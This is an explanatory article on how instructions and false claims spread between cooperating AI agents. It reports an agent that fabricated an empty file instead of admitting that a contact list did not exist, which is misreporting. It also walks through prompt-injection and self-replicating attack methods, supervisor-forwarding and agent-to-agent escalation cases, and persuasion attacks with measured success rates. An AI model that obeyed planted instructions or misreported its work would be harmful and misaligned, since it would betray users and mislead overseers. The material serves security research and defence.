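# Manipulation between cooperating AI agents, and whether an orchestrator can prevent it

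## What is a pipeline of cooperating agents, and where can manipulation enter it?

A large language model is a program that reads a text and computes a likely continuation, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers turn such a model into an agent by giving it a role, tools such as a web browser or an email account, and the ability to take several steps towards a goal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes those steps as a loop in which the agent plans, acts through a tool, observes the result and starts again. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the actions and returns the results to the model as further input.

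A pipeline is a set of cooperating agents in which the output of one becomes input to another. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a developer guide to the company's GPT-5.6 models, recommends the design for work that splits into independent parts, because several agents can then work at once and each has less unrelated material in its input. The guide lists comparing proposals as one use.

Suppose a user wants to compare three suppliers' offers and email a recommendation to her manager. A reader agent opens the offers and extracts prices and terms. An analyst agent compares them and picks an offer. A mailer agent writes and sends the email. A central component, the orchestrator, assigns work to these three agents, called its subagents, and passes on the messages they send back. Apart from the user's one-sentence request, nearly everything these agents read comes from the suppliers or from one another.

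### Why a model cannot reliably tell an instruction from data

The reader agent's harness builds a single input from the developer's description of the agent's job, the orchestrator's request, and the full text of an offer. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes the operation as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the prompt that describes the task, d is the outside data, and ‖ joins the two strings. Whoever wrote d can put instructions in it. In prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, someone places instructions in material that a model will read, and the model follows them instead of its user's. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV that tells the model to ignore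 its earlier instructions and approve him for interview, and the model treats the line as an instruction.

Engineers have met this problem before, in telephone networks and databases. Telephone switches once took their control signals over the same line that carried voices, so a caller could operate them by whistling. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts that the weakness lasted until AT&T redesigned the switch to take its signals over a separate channel. Databases had a similar flaw, in which text from a web form could run as a command in the database language SQL. Parameterised queries prevent this by setting the command's structure before any outside text is added.

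Language models have no equivalent fix, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why. SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data. Natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) presents a theorem that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible when nothing in the architecture enforces a separation between control and data. A model converts every token, whether the developer or a stranger wrote it, into a vector (a list of numbers) in the same space. The theorem rules out a guarantee of prevention, but it doesn't establish how often attacks succeed against any particular model.

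Developers try to mark the boundary by wrapping each part of the input in role tags, which label it as the user's words, the model's own earlier output, or material that a tool returned. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how these tags affect models internally. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from differences that the tags caused in that activity.

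The researchers then applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening, which included passages in the style of a model's private reasoning. With the correct tags in place, the classifier gave an average probability of 85% that those passages were the model's own reasoning. Without any tags, the average was 83%. When the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in the user's tag, which should have marked every word as external, it was 85% again. So the style of a passage outweighed its tag. Confusion about roles was also linked to behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion to 70% where it found the most.

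Ye and colleagues ran these tests on single agents, but the results suggest a risk for pipelines too. Agents routinely send one another fluent requests, and a request planted by a supplier can have the same tone. In OpenAI's system for GPT-5.6, a message between agents reaches the recipient as text, with a short header that gives the message type, task name and sender, followed by a payload. The model reads the header and payload together and has no separate way to check one against the other.

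### Three ways to connect the agents

In a fixed chain, each agent passes its output to the next in a set order. The reader's summary goes to the analyst, and the analyst's recommendation goes to the mailer. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide from December 2024, calls the simplest form prompt chaining and notes that developers can put a check written in ordinary code between any two steps. The mailer never sees the offers, so a planted sentence reaches it only if the reader and the analyst both pass it on.

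A shared message history exposes far more. In Microsoft's "group chat" pattern, an orchestrator chooses which agent speaks next and broadcasts each reply to every other agent. If the reader quotes a planted sentence once, the analyst and the mailer both receive it, and it stays in the history they consult on later turns.

In the hub arrangement, the orchestrator sits between the subagents. It exchanges messages with each of them separately, collects their reports and decides what to pass on. The mailer receives only the assignment the orchestrator wrote for it, so the hub seems like a natural place to stop a bad message. This arrangement also means the orchestrator itself reads every report.

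Real hubs keep agents less separate than the diagram suggests. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* guide for the newer GPT-6 Astra describes a system in which each subagent has its own context, meaning its own body of input text. But when developers attach a working environment, the main agent and all its subagents share one set of files, so one subagent can leave text for another without sending a message. Subagents also inherit the outside tools the developer has configured and the credentials for them. If email is among those tools, the reader can send email as easily as the mailer can, so a planted command no longer has to be passed from one to the other. The division of labour protects the supplier pipeline only if someone deliberately withholds the email tool from the reader.

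The orchestrator can be a language model or ordinary code. Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) describes the "Magentic" pattern, in which a manager model draws up a plan, assigns the parts to specialist agents, reviews progress after each round and replans if the work stalls. Google's *Template agent workflows* describes orchestrators that run subagents in sequence, in parallel or in a loop according to predefined logic, without using a model to decide. A manager model can adapt to a task whose steps nobody could list in advance, but it does so by reading what the subagents write, so their wording could influence its plan, whereas it can't change the order of a fixed sequence.

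However, code is no longer immune to manipulation once it branches on what an agent writes. Google's *Why we built ADK 2.0* recommends a workflow in code for customer refunds, partly to protect against prompt injection. A model reads the complaint, checks it against the refund policy and answers "true" or "false"; the code then issues the refund or closes the ticket. As Google argues, a manipulated model cannot trigger an action for which the workflow has no path, such as deleting the customer database. But the workflow does have a path for refunds, so the code will issue one if a complaint induces the model to answer "true". The sample code only checks whether the letters "true" appear somewhere in the answer, so "untrue" would also trigger a refund.

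### Content and status reports

In the refund example, the answer is both a finding about the complaint and the signal that decides the next step. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes these as data and metadata. Data is the content that agents produce, such as the prices, delivery terms and recommendation in the supplier task. Metadata covers status reports, such as error messages, progress notes and announcements that a step is complete.

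An orchestrator needs status reports to recover from failures, so a wrong status can change which agent runs next and what task it gets, whereas a wrong price only spoils the comparison. In Triedman and colleagues' basic attack, a user asks the system to read a file whose text imitates a permission error and says the file will open only if someone runs it as a program. The file-reading agent reports the "error", and the orchestrator tries to get past it by asking the code-running agent to execute the file. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a component that an outsider tricks into misusing its own authority.

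Developers also do not always give status its own channel. Microsoft's documentation for the group chat pattern includes sample code that ends the conversation when the reviewer's latest message contains the word "approve", and another sample that moves the work from researcher to writer when the researcher's message contains "i have finished". A reviewer that wrote "I cannot approve this" would also end the conversation. These are teaching samples that a careful developer would tighten, but they rest on the common assumption that an agent's account of its own progress is accurate.

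Some status information comes from the harness instead. It is more trustworthy because no model wrote it, but it usually establishes less. OpenAI's guide for GPT-6 Astra warns developers that a completed "create" or "wait" action does not mean that the subagent finished its task. The harness can confirm that a subagent exists and that the wait is over, but the orchestrator has to read the analyst's report or check the work to learn whether the analyst compared all three offers.

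### Where a steering message comes from

A supplier's offer is text from outside the system, and the reader agent that relays it may be working exactly as its developers intended. Triedman and colleagues build their threat model on this case. All the agents are benign, and the attacker cannot address the system directly. He can reach it only through a web page, a file or an email that it may open.

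A steering message can also start with an agent, either because someone has tampered with its instructions or because it has served a different party from the outset. Reid and colleagues caution that a company can let such an agent into its pipeline without noticing. The company may build a system to deal with a human supplier or customer who later starts using an agent, and the pipeline then includes an agent that the company does not govern. For example, if the reader writes to a supplier's sales desk about delivery dates and an agent replies, that agent is working to promote the supplier's sales.

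Sometimes there is no adversary. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event, and one, running on OpenAI's o3 model, referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. It asked another agent, a Claude Sonnet model, to find the list. That agent created an empty file with a fitting name instead of reporting that there was no list, and every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. The search went on for four days, although humans repeatedly told the agents that there was nothing to find. The models are old by now, but the mechanism depends less on their age than on a confident statement, a shared folder and the lack of any record of what the statement was based on.

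Manipulation in a pipeline occurs when a message changes what the receiving agent does or decides, in a direction that the user did not ask for and would reject if she knew the facts or the message's real origin. This definition by effect suits pipelines better than the everyday sense of the word, which implies a manipulator and would exclude the phantom list. Intent varies with the source. The person behind a poisoned offer means to deceive, but the agent that relays it does not. When an agent is compromised, the intent is that of whoever compromised it. An agent that works for another party may only be following that party's instructions, and an honest error involves no intent at all. Reid and colleagues add that words such as "negotiating" or "colluding", applied to agents, describe patterns of behaviour and do not imply human-like intent.

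This definition groups accidents with attacks, which is fair from the receiving agent's perspective, since a false sentence reads the same whether it was written by mistake or on purpose. The difference still matters to the designer of a defence because an attacker, unlike someone making a mistake, can study the defence and rephrase until something gets through.

### A smuggled instruction and a false claim

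In the example of the three offers, one way supplier C could tamper with its own is to insert a command to email the prices of suppliers A and B to an outside address. This is a smuggled instruction, a command that reaches an agent inside what should be data. For it to work, an agent with an email tool has to receive the command, or an assignment derived from it, and act on it. The pipeline then does something the user never requested, and the log shows an email to a strange address.

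In the other version, the offer contains no command, only a false claim that supplier B has recalled its product over a safety fault. This is misleading content, meaning a false or slanted claim that changes what the receiving agent decides. The reader reports the recall because its job is to report what the offers contain. The analyst reasonably marks supplier B down, and the mailer sends the recommendation to the right manager. The user buys from the wrong supplier even though every agent has followed its instructions and used its tools properly.

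Even a model that always separated instructions from data would be no safer against the false claim about a recall, just as a parameterised query can store a false price as easily as a true one. To find out whether supplier B recalled anything, someone has to check a source outside supplier C's offer.

The two categories overlap in status reports. Triedman and colleagues' fake error contained an explicit instruction to run the file, so it was a smuggled instruction in disguise. A subtler offer might state only that its prices have expired and that the valid list is at a certain web address. Although that statement contains no instruction, an orchestrator built to recover from errors may send the reader to the address, and the order then comes from the orchestrator itself.

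## Can an instruction picked up by one agent travel to the others?

In a fixed chain where the reader has no email tool, supplier C's planted command to email out the other suppliers' prices works only if the reader and the analyst both pass it on. Summarising makes this less likely, because a sentence about email is irrelevant to a price comparison. The attacker therefore needs wording that gets each agent to pass the command on.

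### A command that copies itself

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi had demonstrated such wording by March 2024 in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, where a planted text spread from one user's AI email assistant to other users. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested the idea on agents that share a task. Their planted text has four parts. The hijacking part makes an agent abandon its assigned job. The payload contains new jobs for different roles and tools, so an agent with a database and an agent that can run code each have something to do. The data field is a shared note where agents add what they have collected. The self-replication part makes an agent repeat the whole text in its output, so the next agent reads it too.

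Lee and Tiwari write an uninfected pipeline of N agents as a chain of different functions, f₁∘f₂∘…∘f_N(x), in which each agent performs its own task on another's output. Once the injected instruction has spread, every agent follows the same instructions, so the chain becomes one function applied N times. Only the contents of the data field still change from one agent to the next.

In their data theft example, a web reader opens a poisoned document and repeats the text. A database agent copies internal records into the data field and passes everything on. A coding agent then writes a program that sends the records to the attacker's address. The theft needed all three agents because the web reader couldn't open the database and the database agent couldn't send anything out. For scams, malicious links and false content, the text includes an instruction for the last agent to skip the copying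 step, so the user sees the attacker's message without the instructions that produced it.

To measure the spread, the researchers ran GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo in a pipeline where the first agent read emails, PDFs or web pages and later agents had roles such as strategist, summariser, editor and writer. They combined 120 user requests with three kinds of attack to make 360 pairs, and tested data theft separately. The baseline was a planted text without the self-replication part. It made the first agent output a command, and the second agent received this command but no instruction to pass it on.

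When every agent could read the full message history, self-replication raised the success of GPT-4o attacks by only 13.92%, compared with 209% for GPT-3.5. Copying matters less with a full history because later agents can read the first agent's output directly. In data theft with more than three agents, text that did not replicate itself did better by 8.48% on average. Lee and Tiwari attribute this to the extra work that self-replicating text gives agents, which must copy it while also retrieving and handing over data.

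The researchers then gave each agent only part of the history from the agents before it. The self-replicating attack succeeded about 20% less often, because the chain now ended if any one agent failed to copy the text. The baseline attack rarely got past the second agent. Limiting what each agent can see is therefore a weak barrier to a command written to copy itself, though it is a strong one when the command spreads only by chance.

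Longer chains can be less safe than a simple calculation suggests. If each of three agents obeys a command with probability p, and their responses are independent, all three obey with probability p³, which is 73% when p is 0.9 and less than 1% when p is 0.2. But the responses may not be independent, because developers often use the same model in several positions, and a text that works on one copy will probably work on the next. If the agents share a history, the multiplication doesn't apply, because no agent has to relay the command to the next.

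### Spread through conversation and memory

Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that met in random pairs and talked, with one agent compromised at the start. The text reached everyone after an average of 4.7 turns in a town of 10 and 6.3 turns in a town of 20. The number of infected agents rose almost exponentially at first, then levelled off as fewer uninfected agents remained.

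The infection's spread depended on manipulating how the agents' memories were scored. At each turn, the system retrieved three memories rather than the whole conversation, choosing them by how recent, relevant and important they were. A language model scored importance from 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave the planted text an average score of 1.94, so the system retrieved other memories instead and the infection ended after three turns. When the researchers added a sentence addressed to the scoring model, the average rose to 10. The retrieval step was vulnerable because it also relied on a model that read untrusted text.

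### Do stronger models stop the spread?

Attacks succeeded less often against GPT-3.5 than against the more capable GPT-4o. GPT-4o ignored the planted text in 66% of the self-replicating attacks that failed, and GPT-3.5 in only 9%. Lee and Tiwari conclude that GPT-4o recognises injections better. They may be right, but these percentages cover only failed attacks, so they can't establish how often either model resisted. GPT-3.5 frequently garbled the text while copying it, applied the user's request to the planted text, or did nothing useful. Once compromised, GPT-4o copied the text accurately and carried out its part of the attack. Its skill at following long instructions, which makes it useful to users, also made it better at spreading the attack.

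Both models are old, and their success rates don't carry over to the models of late 2026. Research on spread has been slow to adopt newer models. Even a robot study from August 2026 used GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024. A newer model might stop the spread more often by refusing the instruction, but it could also copy the instruction more faithfully when it complies. GPT-4o's results can't establish which effect is larger. A single injection rate for a current model couldn't either, because the rate depends heavily on the wording, as Ye and colleagues found with single agents.

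### One planning prompt for several robots

An attacker needs a self-replicating instruction only when the agents read separate inputs. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tests LLaMAR, a planning system for household robots that does not separate their inputs. LLaMAR uses separate language model calls for three roles. A Planner breaks the user's request into subtasks, an Actor chooses the robots' next actions, and a Verifier judges which subtasks are complete. By default, the Actor handles all the robots in one call. Its prompt contains what every robot currently sees, and its answer gives each robot an action. Text that one robot sees is therefore already in the input that determines what the others do, so no robot has to send a message.

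The researchers ran the system in a simulated kitchen, where the robots had to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. They added a notice to one robot's observations, with a false claim that a mug and an egg were contaminated and an order to destroy them. The claim was meant to make the order plausible, and it seems to have helped. In earlier runs with a single robot, a bare order placed among the observations achieved 20% of the attacker's goals on average, while an order with the contamination story achieved 70%. The researchers regard their rates as an upper bound because they inserted the notice as text, so no camera had to read it.

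With two robots, Alice and Bob, a notice in Alice's view led Bob to carry out at least one destructive action in all five runs, while a notice in Bob's view never affected Alice. With three robots, Alice's notice spread to Bob in 60% of runs and to Charlie in 60%, while a notice in Charlie's view spread to neither. Nagaraja and colleagues conclude that contamination spreads forward through the prompt, in which Alice comes first. On their account, the model has already chosen Alice's action by the time it processes Bob's notice.

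That explanation is hard to reconcile with a single call, since the model receives the whole prompt before it writes any action. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the model tends to give the extra job to a robot further down the list. When both robots saw the notice, Bob averaged 7.2 destructive actions and Alice 2.4. Under either explanation, the robot that read the notice need not be the one that acted on it. When only Alice saw it, she averaged 0.6 destructive actions and Bob 2.0, so an investigator would probably have suspected Bob first.

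Of the study's 252 runs, 30 involved multiple robots and an injection. In 13 of those 30 (43.3%), the robots achieved the attacker's goal and also finished the user's task, so an owner who checked only the fridge would have noticed nothing wrong. The rate was 12.5% in the main single-robot experiment, but those runs included weaker wordings and a harder goal for the attacker, so the number of robots can't account for the whole difference.

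Nagaraja and colleagues next gave each robot its own Actor call, containing only its own observations. In a fresh set of runs with the notice in Alice's view, Bob joined in during 60% of runs with the shared call and 0% with separate calls. The shared call had produced 100% earlier, so rates based on five runs are imprecise. With separate calls, Alice still obeyed the notice, and the team completed half of the attacker's goals.

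The robots still shared a Planner and a memory, and the planted order reached both. In three of the five runs, the Planner gave Bob a list that included subtasks such as breaking the mug. Bob ignored them, apparently because they conflicted with the original request, which remained in his prompt. The researchers then tried twelve new wordings, and only the twelfth made Bob act. It claimed that the egg was contaminating the food he was carrying, so breaking the egg looked like part of his job.

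In all five runs of that version, the claim entered the shared memory, and in four of them Bob's stated reasons began to mention protecting the food. He broke the egg in only one of those four, after the food was in the fridge and he had no work left. In the other three, he kept doing the right things for a false reason, which nobody could have detected from his actions. Separate calls had blocked the direct route, but the claim could still influence Bob through the shared memory, more slowly and less reliably.

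### Warning the agents in advance

If agents pass on bad instructions because they trust one another, a developer could tell them to be more suspicious. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, a paper at the AAAI conference, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured the benefits and drawbacks of doing this. They simulated a chemistry laboratory with seven agents, including a manager that assigned the work and an engineer that controlled a robot. After the agents had begun an ordinary research task, the researchers sent one of the other five agents a message designed to make the laboratory mix an explosive. The attack succeeded if an agent ran code instructing the robot to mix it.

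The agents rarely copied the message word for word. In one run, a compromised agent told the manager that all resources had to go to an urgent customer order. The manager turned this into a routine request to get the robot ready, which looked like normal work from a superior, and the engineer wrote the code. Lee and Tiwari's attack depended on accurate copying, but here the agents adapted the command to each recipient as they paraphrased it, so the attacker didn't have to.

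Peigné and colleagues tested two kinds of defence. One was a general warning in each agent's standing instructions. The other, which they call a vaccine, was a false memory in which the agent had already received a malicious message and handled it safely. The memories involved unrelated incidents, such as a request to send the laboratory's microscope to some address. Each defence had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also tries to stop the spread, for instance by alerting other agents. The researchers ran each condition 36 times on each of five OpenAI models.

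To measure the cost, they gave agents harmless but unusual requests and counted how often they complied.

| Defence | Runs ending in an explosion | Odd but harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3% | 87.1% |
| Passive warning | 12.8% | 52.3% |
| Active warning | 12.2% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 16.7% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 10.0% | 87.6% |

The active vaccine had the lowest explosion rate, but its lead over the two warnings is within the margin of error. Its main advantage, shown in the last column, is that a false memory gave the agents an example of a bad message without making them refuse harmless ones. The warnings made agents suspicious of anything unusual. Under the active warning, one version of GPT-4o accepted 16.7% of the odd requests, down from 91.7%. In the supplier pipeline, an analyst that refused every unexpected request from the reader would be secure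 but not very useful.

These averages combine very different results from different models. On GPT-4o-mini, half the undefended runs ended in an explosion. The passive vaccine made no difference, while the active one cut the share to about 14%. On GPT-3.5, explosions rose from 5 of 36 runs without a warning to 10 with the passive warning and 12 with the active one. A developer can't assume that a warning tested on one model will help another.

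Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that they used only simple attacks, and they tested every defence against the same twelve malicious messages. An attacker who knew about the vaccine could write a message that looked nothing like the remembered incident. They also concede that willingness to follow odd requests is an imperfect measure of cooperation, since good teamwork involves more than compliance.

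### A test of a commercial product

Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes a security test of Amazon Bedrock Agents, a commercial service for building agents and connecting them in groups. Unit 42 is the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The testers used their own accounts to run a sample application for managing household energy. It had a supervisor agent and three specialist agents, all running on Amazon's Nova Premier model.

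The attacker in this test was a legitimate user typing into the chat window. The testers first worked out which of Bedrock's two modes the application used. In one mode the supervisor handles every request, and in the other a router can send simple requests straight to a specialist. They then got the supervisor to describe its specialists in general terms, although its instructions prohibited disclosing information about them. That description let them address a particular specialist, so they asked the supervisor to forward a message unchanged to the solar panel agent, and it did. The solar panel agent then used its ticket tool, intended for faults it couldn't resolve, to file a fraudulent request for a refund and free credits.

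Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. The testers had left its protective features off, and when they switched on the built-in filter for prompt attacks, it stopped everything they had tried. The test shows that a supervisor with default instructions will pass on a hostile message, but not whether the filter would stop an attacker who had time to work around it.

### Findings on MCP and A2A connections

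Agents from different makers increasingly connect through common standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links an agent to tools and data through programs called MCP servers. The Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), created by Google, lets one agent delegate work to another. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) identified three basic weaknesses in MCP's design, one of which is implicit trust between connected servers.

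In October 2026, news outlets reported on demonstrations by an independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, who had tested agents at organisations including Google, JP Morgan Chase and the French government's digital directorate. *MCP pour la communication entre agents* (2026), a machine-written news summary from Le Fil IA, reports that Google and four other organisations acknowledged flaws that could let an attacker use one agent inside a network to send malicious instructions to others. The receiving agent follows the instructions because they come from a trusted agent.

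The researcher had described the idea in June in an Internet-Draft, a working document for internet engineers. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) calls it "protocol pivoting". An instruction hidden in content makes an agent call an internal tool through MCP. The agent then delegates a task through A2A to a second agent, which inherits the first agent's trust and deals with an outside service under the first agent's identity. A security check that covers only one of the protocols misses the move from one to the other.

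The draft describes this as a pattern that needs further study and does not measure how often it works. The flaws in the news reports are also narrower than the headlines suggest. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, a Russian news report, describes two. One, in Google's MCP Toolbox, let an attacker use a redirect to make the server contact internal addresses. Google rated its severity 8 out of 10 and fixed it. The other, in a Rapid7 product, let someone insert data into a database query and scored only 2.7. Both are familiar kinds of software bug that could give a travelling instruction something valuable to reach, but they are not evidence that instructions travel easily.

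A compromised agent can also adjust its approach when another agent refuses, which a poisoned document can't do. PECB Insights recounts a scenario in which a malicious remote agent conversed with a financial assistant over several turns, adapting its messages as it went. The assistant revealed its configuration and chat history, and in a second scenario it bought shares without the user's knowledge.

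### One agent starts another in a Google repository

The most detailed case from a working system involves the public code repository for Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents. Lisichkin (2026), in *I'll Just Call You*, explains how one of the repository's agents could set off another with greater powers. Pillar Security, the security company where Lisichkin works, describes this as the first practical case of its kind in a production system. It was a demonstration that Lisichkin carried out in a replica of the repository's set-up and reported to Google in June, although the OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026) calls it an "attack".

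The weaker agent sorted incoming pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. Anyone could submit one, and the agent could read it, label it and comment on it. The stronger agent started only when a trusted member of the project posted a comment beginning with that agent's name, and it took the rest of the comment as its instructions. However, the sorting agent posted its comments through an account with the status of a trusted collaborator. If a stranger's pull request could make the sorting agent write such a comment, the stranger could start the stronger agent and give it instructions.

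Another researcher had already made the live sorting agent repeat planted text. In the replica, the model at first ignored Lisichkin's attempts to go further. It had instructions to check that contributions followed the project's guidelines, so Lisichkin rewrote the request to look like a step those guidelines required, and it complied. This is another example of the confused deputy, because the gate checked which account had posted the comment but couldn't check whose idea the comment was. The command passed from one agent to the other through the public comment thread, so it didn't need to copy itself or pass through a summary.

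The stronger agent could run shell commands, which its developers had not restricted, and had a credential that could alter pull requests and comments. An attacker could have edited a maintainer's comment, posted an approving review and dismissed the request for a human review, making a malicious change look as though the project had already checked it. Google declined to pay a reward because a person would still have had to merge the change, but it credited Lisichkin and hardened the repository.

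Over the weekend after the initial discovery, the project added two agents with the same weakness. One analysed issues from outsiders, and the other wrote code to fix an issue when a trusted account posted a certain command. The analysing agent used that trusted account, so a planted instruction could make it post the command. The fixing agent was supposed to run only two approved programs, but one of them, the version-control tool git, can launch other programs. Lisichkin recorded a demonstration in which an instruction planted in an issue led to the theft of the account's long-lived access token. Lisichkin could not determine from public information whether that token would have let a thief write directly to the main code.

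## Can one agent mislead another without giving it any instruction?

Supplier C's offer falsely claims that supplier B has recalled its product over a safety fault. This claim can spread between agents without the copying tricks that a planted command needs. A buyer would want to know about a safety recall, so every agent has a good reason to pass it on.

A message can also steer the next agent in subtler ways without containing a command. A reader that mentions B's late deliveries but omits C's favours C without writing anything false. It can also state a guess as confidently as a price it copied from the offer. If three agents repeat a claim from the same document, the analyst may count three confirmations. A report headed "Safety concerns in the three offers" frames safety as more important than price before the analyst has compared anything.

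### Where the claim loses its source

The recall claim first appears in a document under supplier C's name, so its source is clear. A careful reader would report that, according to supplier C, supplier B has recalled its product, and that nothing else in the offers confirms this. But the analyst has to produce a comparison, which groups facts by the supplier they concern, not the supplier that provided them. The claim goes into B's row of the table as "safety recall", without any mention of C. The analyst then lowers B's rating and writes that B has a recall on record. The mailer, which never saw the offers, shortens this to "B is ruled out on safety grounds", and the manager reads a conclusion that sounds as if someone had checked it.

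*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measured how often ordinary rewriting removes a caveat like this one. Each note reported that a planning agent had called an action authorised, and marked the claim as unverified. Other models then rewrote the notes, with no attacker involved. Of 60 summaries, 10–13% lost the caveat outright. Of 250 shorter notes written for an agent's memory, between 36% and 90% lost it, depending on the model. Some notes kept the caveat but separated it from the claim, so a reader could no longer tell what was unverified. Among models acting as safety monitors, those that had respected the caveat approved many more risky actions once it was gone. The models that wrote the memory notes had at most 14 billion parameters, and a claim about authorisation differs from one about a recall, so the rates may not carry over to the supplier pipeline.

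Rewriting can also change the claim itself. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed claims that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted through a chain of five agents. Each agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, although none could verify anything. In a chain of five different models, 94% of the first agent's outputs were still equivalent to the original claim, but only 31% of the fifth agent's were. The average share of unsupported additions in an output rose from 6% to 59%, and 21% of the final outputs contradicted the original. In chains that used a single model throughout, equivalence fell only from 75% to 63%.

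The agents in the mixed chain always ran in the same order, and more than half of the chain's decline came at the fourth agent, Mistral 7B, so that model may explain more of the result than the mixing does. When Cao and Dou attached a record of source and support status to each claim, more than 96% of outputs in the same-model chains stayed equivalent. The record prevents agents from embellishing claims, but they can still pass on a false claim unchanged.

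*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), which tested handoffs on six models, attributes most of the loss to repeatedly summarising summaries rather than to summarising once. A developer could avoid this by giving the analyst the original passage from the offer. But the analyst would then also read any command hidden in supplier C's text, so a protection against misleading content can increase exposure to smuggled instructions.

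### One agent that never changes its mind

In a group discussion, an agent can argue for a false claim round after round, whereas in a chain the claim passes each agent once. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), a March paper by Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, reports research on this at CISPA, a German centre for information security. An idw press release, *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), drew attention to the work in September. The attacking agent in the study cannot alter the other agents' instructions, but it sends ordinary messages that defend one wrong answer and never gives way.

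The researchers borrowed the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists use to describe how opinions change in human groups. Each agent i has a belief b_i(t) at round t, which consists of a probability for every possible answer. Its belief in the next round is

b_i(t+1) = γ_i s_i + (1 − γ_i) α_i b_i(t) + (1 − γ_i)(1 − α_i) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t)

Here s_i is agent i's belief before the discussion, and γ_i, its stubbornness, is the weight it keeps on that belief. The second term, which grows with α_i, is the influence of its current belief. The third is the influence of the other agents, where w_ij is the share of its attention agent i gives to agent j.

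If the honest agents have no stubbornness (γ = 0) and give their peers at least some weight, one agent that never changes its belief will eventually bring every agent connected to it to the same belief. The others keep shifting towards the average of what they hear, and only the attacker's belief stays fixed. Paying the attacker little attention slows this process but doesn't prevent it.

If the honest agents are somewhat stubborn, the group settles on a compromise. How far the attacker moves it depends on the attacker's position and on ψ, the share of an honest agent's final belief that comes from other agents rather than from its own starting point. In a group of six agents with one attacker, ψ at 0.5 and attention spread equally, Abedini and colleagues' formulas imply that an attacker at the hub, through which all messages pass, accounts for 58% of the group's average final belief. Its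 share is 31% if every agent hears every other, and 23% if it is an outer agent connected only to the hub. To exceed half when every agent hears every other, the attacker would need more than two-thirds of each honest agent's attention. As an outer agent, it couldn't exceed half even with all of the hub's attention.

The researchers tested the model on six real language models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B. Groups of agents held ten-round discussions of multiple-choice questions, 100 on common sense and 100 on choosing the right software tool. The attack success rate was the share of honest agents that began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, counting only questions that the group got right without an attacker. In groups of six, the rate averaged 65% with the attacker at the hub, 33% when every agent heard every other agent, and 24% with the attacker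 in an outer position.

The equation also matched the beliefs the agents reported. Once fitted to the earlier rounds, it explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three, depending on the model and the questions. That is a good fit for such a simple formula, but the agents' prompts told them how agreeable and how persuasive to be, and they had no outside evidence to consult. Agents that could look up the answer might behave differently.

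The hub figure is for a compromised orchestrator, and supplier C can't compromise the orchestrator just by writing a false sentence in its offer. The agent that reads and believes the sentence is an outer agent, and it has no instructions to stick to its position. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) found a similar difference between central and outer agents when the input was biased. Bias introduced at the central agent changed the outer agents' decisions by about 27% on the paper's measure, but bias at one to three outer agents hardly affected the central agent's final decision.

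As a defence, Abedini and colleagues had the system's owner score each agent on ten warm-up questions with known answers and display the score beside its messages. On Qwen3-235B, this cut the attack success rate from 22% to 3%. But an attacker that answered the warm-up questions correctly and then lied succeeded 61% of the time, because the other agents relied on its high score. When the owner also checked a random fifth of the later questions, the rate fell to 8%. On GPT-5 mini, the rate was still 35% after these checks, well above the 19% without any scores. A supplier's agent that is right about every price but wrong about one recall would be hard to catch this way, particularly since nobody has a known answer to check the recall against.

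### False facts, persuasion and group pressure

A false fact can do damage even when no agent stubbornly defends it. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave three openly available models short false passages relevant to the question they had to answer. A single agent's accuracy fell by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and task. Irrelevant or empty passages usually lowered it by no more than 6 points. It made little difference whether the passage read like a rumour, propaganda or a plain statement, so supplier C wouldn't need to write cleverly.

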